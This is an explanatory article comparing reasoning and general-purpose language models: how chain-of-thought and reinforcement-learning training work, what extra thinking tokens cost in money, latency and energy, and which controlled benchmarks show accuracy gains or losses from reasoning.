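# Reasoning models and general-purpose language models: cost, accuracy and recovery from early errors

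## What separates a reasoning model from a general-purpose one?

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these programs, and since late 2024 developers have built them in two styles. Both use the same underlying machinery, but a general-purpose model answers a question more or less at once, while a reasoning model first writes out long working that the user often never sees. This working takes time and money. It makes some answers far better and leaves others unchanged, and it sometimes starts with a mistake.

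### One token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,669 of them, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Given some text, the network computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software around the network then picks one. It can take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the lengthened text, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability that a model gives the answer $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a question $x$ is therefore a product:

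$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The terms after the bar include the question and the prefix, which is every token the model has already written. Since the network runs once per token, a longer answer takes more computation. The model also can't delete what it has written. A wrong number in line three stays in the text that line twenty depends on, and the model can only correct it by writing something later that overrules it.

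### The chain of thought

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a model answering the same question under two different prompts. The question was how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a similar problem with only its final answer, the model answered 27. When the prompt also showed the steps for the similar problem, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Once the 3 was in the text, the model could use it in the second sum. These intermediate steps are called a chain of thought.

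Eight worked examples in the prompt more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. On single-step problems, scores improved only slightly or fell. Small models gained nothing because they wrote fluent chains of reasoning that made no sense.

Wei and colleagues then tested two simpler explanations for the gain. The first was that any extra tokens help because they allow more computation, so they had models write a row of dots, as long as the equation the problem needed, before answering. The second was that the worked examples just bring relevant knowledge to the surface, in which case the steps should help even after the answer, so they tried placing them there. Both variants scored about the same as ordinary prompting. The gain came from the content of the text written before the answer, as one would expect from the formula.

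Models soon turned out not to need worked examples. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how the instruction "Let's think step by step" was enough to start a chain of reasoning. But a small error could spoil such a chain. When Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from one model, 46% of the chains were almost right, with a minor error such as a miscalculation or a missing step. Checking the work would catch some of these errors, and models began to do so routinely once developers trained them on the outcome of the chain.

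### Training on answers a program can check

OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) attributes o1's reasoning ability to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. The post doesn't describe the training in enough detail to reproduce it. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed training method for a reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

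DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) that had so far learned only to predict web pages and e-books. A template told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A program checked the final answer against the known one or, for coding problems, ran the code on test cases. A correct answer earned a reward and a correct format earned another of equal weight. No rule touched the reasoning itself. Training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

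$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

In a simplified example without the format reward, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. A clipping rule limits how far one update can push, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing. The method therefore needs problems that the model can solve some of the time.

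DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these updates with 32 questions in each. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew throughout to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, though the reward did not take length into account. This was probably because attempts that included checks and second tries reached the right answer more often. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in the chains. In one chain, the model stopped in the middle of an equation, wrote "Wait, wait" and reworked the problem from the start. When DeepSeek raised the length limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, accuracy and length both jumped.

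This first version, R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To get the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable example chains of reasoning, more reinforcement learning and ordinary chat data. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the extra training cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. A reasoning model can therefore share a base model with a general-purpose one and differ only in its later training.

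The recipe needs a reliable checker, which also gives a first idea of where to expect gains. Essays have no such checker, and for tasks like that *DeepSeek-R1* reports using human annotation and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Software engineering has checkers, but they run slowly, so DeepSeek applied little of this training there and saw no huge improvement over its general-purpose model. R1 also tended to overthink easy questions.

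### From separate models to a setting

At first, users who wanted a model to reason had to choose a separate one. OpenAI sold GPT-4o, which answered directly, and o1, which reasoned first. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 12% on the 2024 AIME, a math exam, and o1 scored 74%, though human judges did not prefer the early version of o1 on some language tasks. OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought and showed users a summary. DeepSeek had a similar pair in DeepSeek-V3 and R1.

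In April 2025 Qwen3 combined reasoning first and answering directly in one network. In thinking mode, the model reasons between an opening and a closing marker. To turn thinking off, the software writes an empty pair of markers at the start of the model's turn (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). Training has taught the model to answer directly after an empty pair.

Three months later, the Qwen team wrote, "We decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode," in a statement quoted by the cloud company Nebius (2025). It aimed to improve quality by training the two kinds of model separately. The team then released paired versions labeled Instruct and Thinking. The large Thinking model "supports only thinking mode," according to its Qwen page. Qwen3-Omni, which also handles images and audio, still comes as such a pair, but the newer Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models again let users switch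 thinking on or off, as the model list in *S1Arena-MM* (2026) shows. Open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models, have not settled on one design.

The leading closed models moved toward making reasoning a setting. In August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and several reasoning models in ChatGPT. According to 9to5Mac, it could answer quickly or reason more deeply depending on the request. Developers using the API could set the reasoning effort themselves. The default for GPT-5.1 was "none," according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, so the model did not reason unless a developer changed the setting.

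Since then, top-of-the-range models have been losing the option to turn reasoning off. For *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*, the software developer Simon Willison ran one drawing prompt at every reasoning level. GPT-5.6 Sol gave an answer at "none," but the entry for GPT-6 Astra is "Not available." According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Astra's lowest level is "low," while smaller models such as GPT-6 Luna still accept "none." Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has five levels, from "low" to "max," and no off switch. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a developer tries to disable thinking, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

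A model whose reasoning can't be switched off may still skip it on some prompts. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Claude almost always thinks at high effort but may skip thinking on simpler problems at lower levels. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*, saw the same pattern when he asked for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. He got no reasoning text at "low" and "medium", so at those settings the reasoning model behaved like a general-purpose one on that prompt.

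The labels are also imprecise. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* calls its levels relative guidelines and does not guarantee a particular number of tokens. The same label may not mean the same amount of thinking in two different models. Defaults differ even within one company, with Claude Opus 5.5 set to "medium" and Fable 5.2 to "high."

### Three ways to compare

Researchers can use three kinds of comparison to find out what reasoning adds, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from mixing them up.

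The cleanest comparison runs one model at different thinking settings, so that the network, its size and its training data stay fixed. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark of teamwork under unequal information, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), thinking raised Qwen3-32B's main score only from 0.985 to 0.992, because the model was already near the ceiling. These gaps are about the best available estimates of how much reasoning affects a particular task.

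The test setup alone can produce a gap between thinking and non-thinking modes. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the GSM8K problems with a limit of 256 tokens on the whole output, and the model scored 87.5% with thinking off and 18.0% with thinking on. The reasoning itself seemed fine, but 98.6% of the thinking responses hit the limit before they finished, and the few that finished were all correct. Thinking mode caught up only when the limit reached 2,048 tokens. Thinking can also be turned off in more than one way. *S1Arena-MM* tested some models both in their official non-thinking mode and in thinking mode with an empty thought, and several scored 2.0 to 6.4 points lower on images and video with the empty thought.

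Sibling versions share a base network and differ in what developers did to it afterwards, as V3 and R1 do. That later training changes more than the reasoning. R1-Zero and R1 share a base and both write long chains of thought, yet R1-Zero scored 46.6 and R1 scored 83.3 on IF-Eval, a test of following explicit instructions. So if a Thinking model scores higher or lower than its Instruct sibling on a test like that, the chain of thought may have little to do with the difference. Sibling tests still count as matched comparisons, as single-model tests do, because both hold most things equal.

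The remaining option is to set a reasoning model beside an unrelated general-purpose one. This is the easiest comparison to run and the hardest to interpret. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* shows why, because it tests base models, before any developer has trained them to chat or to reason at length:

| Base model | Parameters | GPQA (graduate science) | MATH (competition problems) | MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) |
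|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 27B | 26.26 | 51.78 | 52.88 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 109B | 40.40 | 51.66 | 56.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32B | 47.97 | 57.70 | 55.10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72B | 45.88 | 62.12 | 58.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | 49.49 | 61.62 | 65.54 |

Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B are close in size but 23 points apart on GPQA. If someone turned the Qwen network into a reasoning model, left the Gemma network as a general-purpose one and published the gap, most of it could have existed before the reasoning training. Size accounts for some of the differences between models. Within the Qwen2.5 generation, the 72-billion-parameter model beats the 32-billion one by 4.4 points on MATH. Age accounts for more, since Qwen3-32B beats its same-sized predecessor by over 10 points on MMLU-Pro. Training data matters too, and Alibaba gave Qwen3 a larger share of science, code and reasoning text in the second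 stage of its pre-training.

OpenAI's original comparison of GPT-4o and o1 has some of this problem, because the announcement doesn't give the size of either model and most of its tests ran o1 at the maximum compute setting. Still, training to reason plausibly explains most of the 62-point gap on AIME, since DeepSeek got a rise of the same size on the same exam starting from a single known base model.

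Outsiders can rarely make that kind of check on today's leading models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the parameter count, architecture or training data of Claude Opus 5. Anyone who compares it with another company's model therefore can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of those other differences.

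## How much more time and money does a reasoning answer take?

Two short formulas give most of the answer. Companies that sell access to their models charge one rate for input tokens, which the user sends, and a higher rate for output tokens, which the model writes. For a single question,

$$\text{price}=\text{input tokens}\times\text{input price}+\text{output tokens}\times\text{output price}$$

The wait is roughly

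$$\text{latency}\approx\text{time to first token}+\frac{\text{output tokens}}{\text{output speed}}$$

Time to first token is the delay while the request queues and the model reads the prompt. Thinking tokens count as output in both formulas, even when the company hides them from the user. With a short prompt, a model that writes seven times as many tokens therefore costs about seven times as much and takes about seven times as long.

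### One drawing at five settings

Willison's drawing test gives simple numbers to put into the formulas. His prompt was 16 tokens long, and OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Astra were $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, or 0.001 and 0.005 cents per token. At low effort, Astra wrote 1,906 tokens:

$$16\times 0.001+1906\times 0.005=9.55\ \text{cents}$$

Nearly all of that is output. Willison's comparison doesn't include timings, so the last column below assumes 60 tokens a second and leaves out the time to first token. That speed is close to the 62.2 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists for a rival model of similar price.

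| Effort setting | Output tokens | Cost (cents) | Estimated seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 1,906 | 9.55 | 32 |
| medium | 2,560 | 12.82 | 43 |
| high | 3,671 | 18.37 | 61 |
| xhigh | 6,766 | 33.85 | 113 |
| max | 12,638 | 63.21 | 211 |

Raising the setting from low to max lengthens the response time from half a minute to three and a half minutes. Most of the longer wait probably passes before any of the drawing appears. If the drawing itself takes about 1,900 tokens, the max run used about 10,700 for thinking, which took about three minutes. Testers such as Artificial Analysis, on its *Claude Fable 5* page, therefore report the time to the first token separately from the time to the first token of the final answer.

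GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model in the same test, can also run with reasoning off, so the same model can be compared with and without it. Sol wrote 1,961 tokens at "none," 2,772 at "low" and 16,180 at "max," which cost 5.90, 8.33 and 48.55 cents. The "low" answer cost 41% more than the "none" answer, and the "max" answer cost about eight times as much. Sol wrote slightly fewer tokens at "high" than at "medium," but Willison ran each setting only once, so small differences mean little.

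The multiple can also be much smaller. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, ran Qwen3.8-27B on 90 AIME problems with thinking on and off. It wrote 10,506 tokens per problem with thinking and 5,991 without. The second number is presumably so high because the model still worked through the problem in its visible answer. At the roughly 48 tokens a second they measured, that is about 219 seconds with thinking and 125 without. On MATH-500, an easier set, thinking added only 21% more tokens.

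### The price of a single token

Early reasoning models also cost 10 to 80 times as much per token as non-reasoning alternatives, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of model prices. Within two quarters, the price ratio fell from 83 to 0.51, mainly because of DeepSeek-R1's low price, so a reasoning token cost about half as much as an ordinary one.

OpenAI's older reasoning model o1 still costs $60 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for the general-purpose GPT-4o, according to the price table in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), dated September 24, 2026. But o3, a newer reasoning model, costs $8. Grok 4.20 costs $2.50 with or without reasoning, and GPT-5.6 costs the same per token at every effort level. In current models like these, the extra cost of reasoning comes from the number of tokens.

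### What the top effort levels cost

One drawing is weak evidence about typical work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at all five effort levels on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. From low to max effort, output grew elevenfold, from 13.1 million to 143.7 million tokens, and the score rose from 58 to 66. The last step, from xhigh to max, raised the score from 65 to 66 and the average cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

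These scores are comparable only within one version of the index. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests, for example by replacing version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, with version 4.0 (*Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*). Its later page for Fable 5.1 lists a score of 50 and a cost of $10.85 per task. The model didn't get worse or more expensive per token, so the difference between a September score and a November score mostly reflects the change in the tests.

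### When the model works in many steps

Many people now use models as agents, which take one step at a time and run commands or read files in between. At each step the model receives the whole history again, so input tokens pile up. Providers charge less for history that the model has recently processed, which they call cached input, and the price formula needs a third term:

$$\text{price}=\text{fresh input}\times p_{\text{fresh}}+\text{cached input}\times p_{\text{cached}}+\text{output}\times p_{\text{out}}$$

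*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding tasks with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. At low effort, output made up 3.6% of the tokens but 53.6% of the cost, while cached input made up 89.9% of the tokens and 26.8% of the cost. At max effort, output still accounted for half the cost, and cached input's share of the cost rose to 37.6% because the model rereads more history in longer runs.

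Higher effort makes an agent cost more because the model writes more at each step and takes more steps. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, measured both effects for eight models. They looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, so the extra effort did not improve success. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks in real code repositories, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost per task rose with effort from $0.27 to $1.24. The average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4, and input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60, nearly half of the total increase. Across all models and tests, the largest cost difference between the lowest and highest settings was 42-fold.

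Turning reasoning off did not always save money either. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning effort set to "none" as it did at "low." It reached the same result but averaged 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting, so the figure for any single task is noisy, but costs rose with effort across models and tests.

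### Why a cheaper model can cost more

Because the number of tokens matters so much, a model with a lower list price can cost more to run. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight widely used models on 12 tasks, including competition math, science questions, programming and agent work. They compared every pair of models on each task, and in 32% of the 336 comparisons, the model with the lower list price (input price plus output price) cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more across all the tasks. An earlier version of the study, with nine tasks and GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.4, found reversals in 21.8% of comparisons.

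One example of a reversal is an AIME problem about a lottery, which Chen and colleagues gave to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in that earlier version. Both models answered correctly, and their visible answers were about the same length, at 562 and 586 tokens. But GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. GPT-5.2's answer cost about 1.4 cents at $14 per million output tokens, while Gemini 3 Flash's cost about 3.7 cents at $3 per million.

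To check whether thinking tokens were the main cause of the reversals, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill as if thinking were free. The average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8. The revised study adds another cause, the number of steps an agent takes, which varied up to tenfold between models on the same task.

The most extreme reversal was on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, where Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 despite a lower list price. But Chen and colleagues ran Haiku without extended thinking, so the comparison is between a reasoning model and a general-purpose one. The gap is close to what the price formula would predict when only one model thinks at length. Chen and colleagues also analyzed cost separately from accuracy, so a reversal doesn't mean that the more expensive run was poor value.

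### The same question can cost ten times as much

Buyers can't know the price of an answer in advance, even after choosing a model and a setting. Chen and colleagues ran three models six times each on 60 AIME problems, with identical prompts. On average, the longest chain of thought for a problem had 2.6 times as many tokens as the shortest. The ratio reached 9.7 on one problem for GPT-5 Mini but never exceeded 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. With random sampling, an early token can lead to a short solution or a long one.

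Chen and colleagues also tried to predict the cost of a question before sending it. Always guessing a model's average cost gave an average error of 4.0 cents. The best method, which looked up the cost of similar earlier questions, still had an average error of 3.1 cents.

A few long reasoning chains can account for a large share of the total cost. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, ran Claude Fable 5 once on each of the 30 AIME problems of 2026, and it solved them all. The median call cost about 10 cents, but the average was about 22 cents, partly because the most expensive call cost $1.99, almost a third of the total. A budget based on the median would have covered only about half of the actual cost.

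Moon also found a cost difference between two settings that should be equivalent. Anthropic's documentation gives high effort as the default for Claude Sonnet 5, but over 150 calls each, explicitly requesting high effort cost an average of 8.0 cents per call, while leaving the setting out cost 7.0 cents. Moon's statistical interval for the gap excludes zero, but the explicit request always went first, which may have affected the result. Either way, a 15% difference in a small test is weak evidence that one setting is cheaper.

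### Hundreds of tokens for a one-word answer

Reasoning models can write a lot even when a question needs no reasoning. *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 comparison by the AI company Nous Research, included five such questions, one of which asked for the capital of Australia. Every model answered them correctly, but the reasoning models used hundreds of tokens per question on average.

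When asked which continent Brazil is on, DeepSeek's R1-0528 wrote more than a hundred words of reasoning, including about whether the question came from a school assignment and whether to mention the southern hemisphere. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b restated the question and answered it. On questions like this one, most open-weight models used about four times as many tokens as the closed models that used the fewest, and Mistral's Magistral models used up to ten times as many.

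One such answer costs little. At Astra's prices, 300 thinking tokens cost 1.5 cents, and at 60 tokens a second they add five seconds. The expense adds up for a service that answers millions of simple questions, and five seconds is a long wait for a simple fact, such as the name of a continent.

Nous Research found that the gap in token use between models shrank on harder material, where open-weight models used less than twice as many tokens as closed ones. The gap could still be large on a single problem. On an AIME problem about apple trees, R1-0528 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. The gpt-oss model wrote its reasoning in abbreviated language and rechecked a result far less often after finding it. Among logic puzzles, those with no solution led to the longest chains of reasoning, because the models tried many approaches before giving up.

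These counts come from five runs per question at high effort, and the models are now more than a year old. The exact ratios are out of date, but they show that chain length depends on training as well as on question difficulty.

### Energy

Users don't pay for electricity directly, but its use rises with the number of tokens, as price does. Luo and colleagues measured the power of the whole server, including processors and fans, while Qwen3.8-27B solved AIME problems. Each problem took 313.2 kilojoules (87 watt-hours) with thinking and 178.2 kilojoules (50 watt-hours) without. Energy per token was the same in both modes to within 1%, so the 76% increase came almost entirely from the extra tokens.

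The absolute energy figures are much higher than a commercial service's would be. Luo and colleagues ran one problem at a time, which used about 30 joules per token. When the same server handled up to about 20 chat requests at once, it used 0.92 joules per token. Providers group requests into batches like this whenever they can.

Long chains of reasoning reduce the number of answers a server can process in one batch, because the server keeps data in memory for every token so far while the model writes an answer. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that one Nvidia B200 chip running Qwen 3 32B could process 512 ordinary chat answers at once, but only 128 answers to reasoning problems. The reasoning answers were 11 times as long and used 2.1 times as much energy per token. As a result, each reasoning answer used 2,192 joules, 23 times the 95 joules used by a chat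 answer.

Chung and colleagues tested one model in two modes, but the chat questions were easier and needed less text, so part of the 23-fold gap comes from the difference in questions. They also counted only the electricity used by the chip, which accounted for 55–59% of the power in Luo and colleagues' server.

Energy estimates for commercial services are much less certain. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates and estimated that a short chat answer uses 0.34 watt-hours and a reasoning answer 4.7, about 14 times as much. The reasoning figure could lie between 1.1 and 34 watt-hours, and nine of the ten estimates behind it come from one study that modeled energy use instead of measuring it. If a billion people each asked for ten reasoning answers a day, at 4.7 watt-hours each, the answers would use about 2 gigawatts on average, roughly the output of two large nuclear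 reactors. The same number of short chat answers would use about 0.14 gigawatts.

Comparisons between unrelated models are harder to interpret and vary just as widely. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, DeepSeek R1 used 1.7 times as much energy as Mistral Large 3, a general-purpose model of about the same size. Qwen3 4B used 14.3 times as much as the slightly smaller Gemma2 2B.

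### Shorter chains in late 2026

Developers have a reason to cut thinking tokens, since each one takes computing time. Nous Research found in 2025 that closed models were using fewer tokens from one version to the next, while newer DeepSeek and Qwen models used more. Some models released in the second half of 2026 have reduced their token use further.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra at max effort used about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of coding tasks. On the broader Intelligence Index, it used about 10% fewer output tokens for the same score. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for Astra, so a coding task cost about the same with either model, and an average Intelligence Index task cost 75% more with Astra.

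OpenAI's next releases were cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November with a 20% lower list price. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the original Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task, mostly because Sol's tokens cost a fifth as much. OpenAI's models now generally use the fewest output tokens for a given score, and Claude Fable 5.2 is the only model from another company that competes on this measure.

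Token use hasn't fallen everywhere. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5, with both at max effort. Anthropic had cut the price of cached input by 75%, which saved about $1.40 per task on the index, but an average task still cost 20% more than with Fable 5.

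## In which controlled tests does extra reasoning improve accuracy?

Extra reasoning helps most on problems with one right answer that a model can reach in steps, such as competition math, ciphers, logic puzzles and programming. Scores on these often rise by ten points or more. The gain is smaller for looking up facts or following instructions, and extra reasoning can lower accuracy when the task is to pick up a pattern from examples. These results come from tests with known answers, so they don't show how well reasoning models do in medicine, finance or engineering.

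### Math, puzzles and code

The 62-point gains that OpenAI and DeepSeek reported come from the AIME, an exam whose questions are widely available online, so a model may have seen them in training. To reduce this problem, the FlagEval team at BAAI, a research institute in Beijing, wrote or collected new questions for its *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025). The team ran each question four times per model and tested several models with thinking both on and off. Each cell below gives the percent accuracy without thinking, then with it. For GPT-5, the two figures are for the "minimal" and "high" effort settings.

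| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | 47.4 → 63.2 | 51.3 → 59.2 | 31.6 → 48.7 | 50.0 → 89.5 |
| College coursework | 46.3 → 62.8 | 51.8 → 57.3 | 54.3 → 54.9 | 40.9 → 75.6 |
| Connections word puzzle | 34.7 → 53.2 | 45.2 → 59.7 | 20.2 → 24.2 | 8.1 → 94.4 |
| Programming contests | 18.4 → 21.3 | 19.1 → 35.3 | 39.7 → 33.1 | 41.9 → 74.3 |
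| Following instructions | 75.0 → 70.6 | 68.9 → 70.2 | 62.7 → 75.9 | 70.2 → 88.6 |
| Questions on long documents | 88.3 → 89.3 | 86.7 → 82.8 | 82.3 → 84.5 | 76.2 → 79.6 |

Connections is a New York Times puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups of four related words. A first grouping often leaves a word that fits nowhere, and a chain of thought lets the model go back and regroup. Most of the document questions, by contrast, asked for facts stated in a research paper in the model's prompt, so there was little to work out.

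Small differences in this table mean little, because each task had only 19 to 103 questions and some scores varied by about ten points between runs. Gemini's score dropped on programming because some of its programs assumed a different input format from the one in the examples.

GPT-5 gained the most from extra reasoning, but its gains overstate the benefit because a model built to reason can be unusually weak when its reasoning is restricted. At minimal effort, it solved 8.1% of the Connections puzzles, while GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, solved 50.0%. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 86 points higher than at minimal effort but only 44 points higher than GPT-4.1.

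### How much comes from training and how much from longer thinking

About a year after o1's release, the research group Epoch AI tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of writing more before the answer. It first needed a common unit for gains on different tests, and it chose the computing power used for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. More of this computing power reliably brings higher scores. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's models and read off how much computing power a general-purpose model would have needed to match a reasoning model:

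$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{\text{pre-training compute needed to match the reasoning model}}{\text{pre-training compute of the general-purpose model}}$$

GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pre-training compute to match o1 at high effort on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard graduate-level science questions. Across three math and science tests, estimates of this multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the cost of training.

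Epoch AI used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which runs with or without extended thinking, to separate the gain from reasoning training from the gain from longer thinking. It assumed that this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. Under that assumption, the improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking comes from the training, and the further improvement with extended thinking comes from longer thinking. The two gains were roughly equal. Because they multiply, a tenfold total gain would mean about a threefold gain from each.

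This split is rough. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5, so part of the share credited to training may come from writing more. Anthropic called 3.7 an upgraded version of 3.5, which makes the assumed relationship between them plausible but doesn't confirm it. The estimate also depends on how much thinking the tester allows, and Epoch AI itself calls the figures highly uncertain.

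Epoch AI also compared reasoning and general-purpose models on all the tests in its database. About 10% of the tests showed essentially no gain, and most of the others showed gains of more than five points. Scores barely improved on creative writing or on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where someone took a photo. The share of everyday tasks without a gain is probably higher than 10%, because benchmark designers prefer questions with checkable answers, and reasoning training works best on those.

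### The 2024 rule that reasoning is for math

An older finding about prompted chains of thought suggested a much narrower benefit. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which first appeared in 2024, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) analyzed over 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Asking for a chain of thought gave large gains on math and logic and much smaller ones elsewhere.

The clearest example came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to physics, where models scored almost the same with and without a chain of thought unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign. Sprague and colleagues then separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Much of the gain from chain of thought came from carrying out symbolic steps such as arithmetic, which a dedicated solver program did even better.

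The review covers general-purpose models prompted to reason, so its conclusion doesn't directly apply to models trained to reason. Trained reasoning has since improved results on word puzzles and ciphers, which involve no equations. Trying out possibilities and checking them still helps on those tasks, so the later results extend the review's 2024 conclusion more than they contradict it.

### Telling a reasoning model to think step by step

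Much advice on prompting still recommends the phrase "think step by step." *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested whether the phrase helps current models by running each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 25 times per condition. In one condition the prompt told the model to answer directly, and in another it told the model to think step by step.

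Among reasoning models, the instruction to think step by step raised average accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini but lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answers took 20–80% longer. These models already reason without the instruction, so the test shows that prompting them to reason more adds little accuracy, but it doesn't measure the benefit of reasoning itself.

General-purpose models gained more on average, up to 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 25 repetitions also exposed a cost that a single run would have hidden. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 17.2% fewer questions right in all 25 runs when it reasoned step by step. The two findings are compatible, because a small chance of error matters a great deal under such a strict standard. If a model answers a question correctly 96% of the time, its chance of 25 right answers in a row is only

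$$0.96^{25}\approx 0.36$$

Reasoning can therefore raise average accuracy by getting more hard questions right, while adding occasional mistakes on easy ones. The average matters more to someone who asks a question once, but a service that must give every customer the same right answer has reason to care about the strict measure.

### Picking up a pattern from examples

General-purpose models that answer directly have matched or beaten reasoning models on pattern-based in-context learning tasks, which Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied in *The Curse of CoT*. In these tasks, the prompt shows a model a few input-output pairs that all follow one hidden rule, and the model must produce the output for a new input. The rule might transform a grid of symbols, change a list of numbers or translate a sentence into an artificial language. The examples contain no worked steps.

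Across nine such datasets and 16 general-purpose models, direct answers beat chain-of-thought answers by an average of 5.1 points. Zheng and colleagues then tested three reasoning models on three of the datasets. The closest match is between the siblings DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1:

| | DeepSeek-V3, direct | DeepSeek-R1, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| COGS (sentences to an artificial language) | 30.80% | 24.00% |
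| RAVEN (visual patterns in text form) | 21.05% | 27.56% |
| Average over three datasets | 26.46% | 26.81% |
| Weighted token cost per question | 190 | 2,432 |

The average is the same, although R1 lost almost seven points on one dataset and gained more than six on another. The other two reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, averaged 18.68% and 13.51%, worse than all four general-purpose models in the comparison. As a group, the reasoning models used about 40 times as many output tokens and 12 times as many tokens including the prompt.

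Extra reasoning can lower accuracy partly because everything a model writes before its answer pushes the examples further back in the text. Zheng and colleagues tested this by having general-purpose models recite Shakespeare sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer. When they instead put the model's own reasoning before the examples, accuracy recovered much of the way but stayed below that of direct answering.

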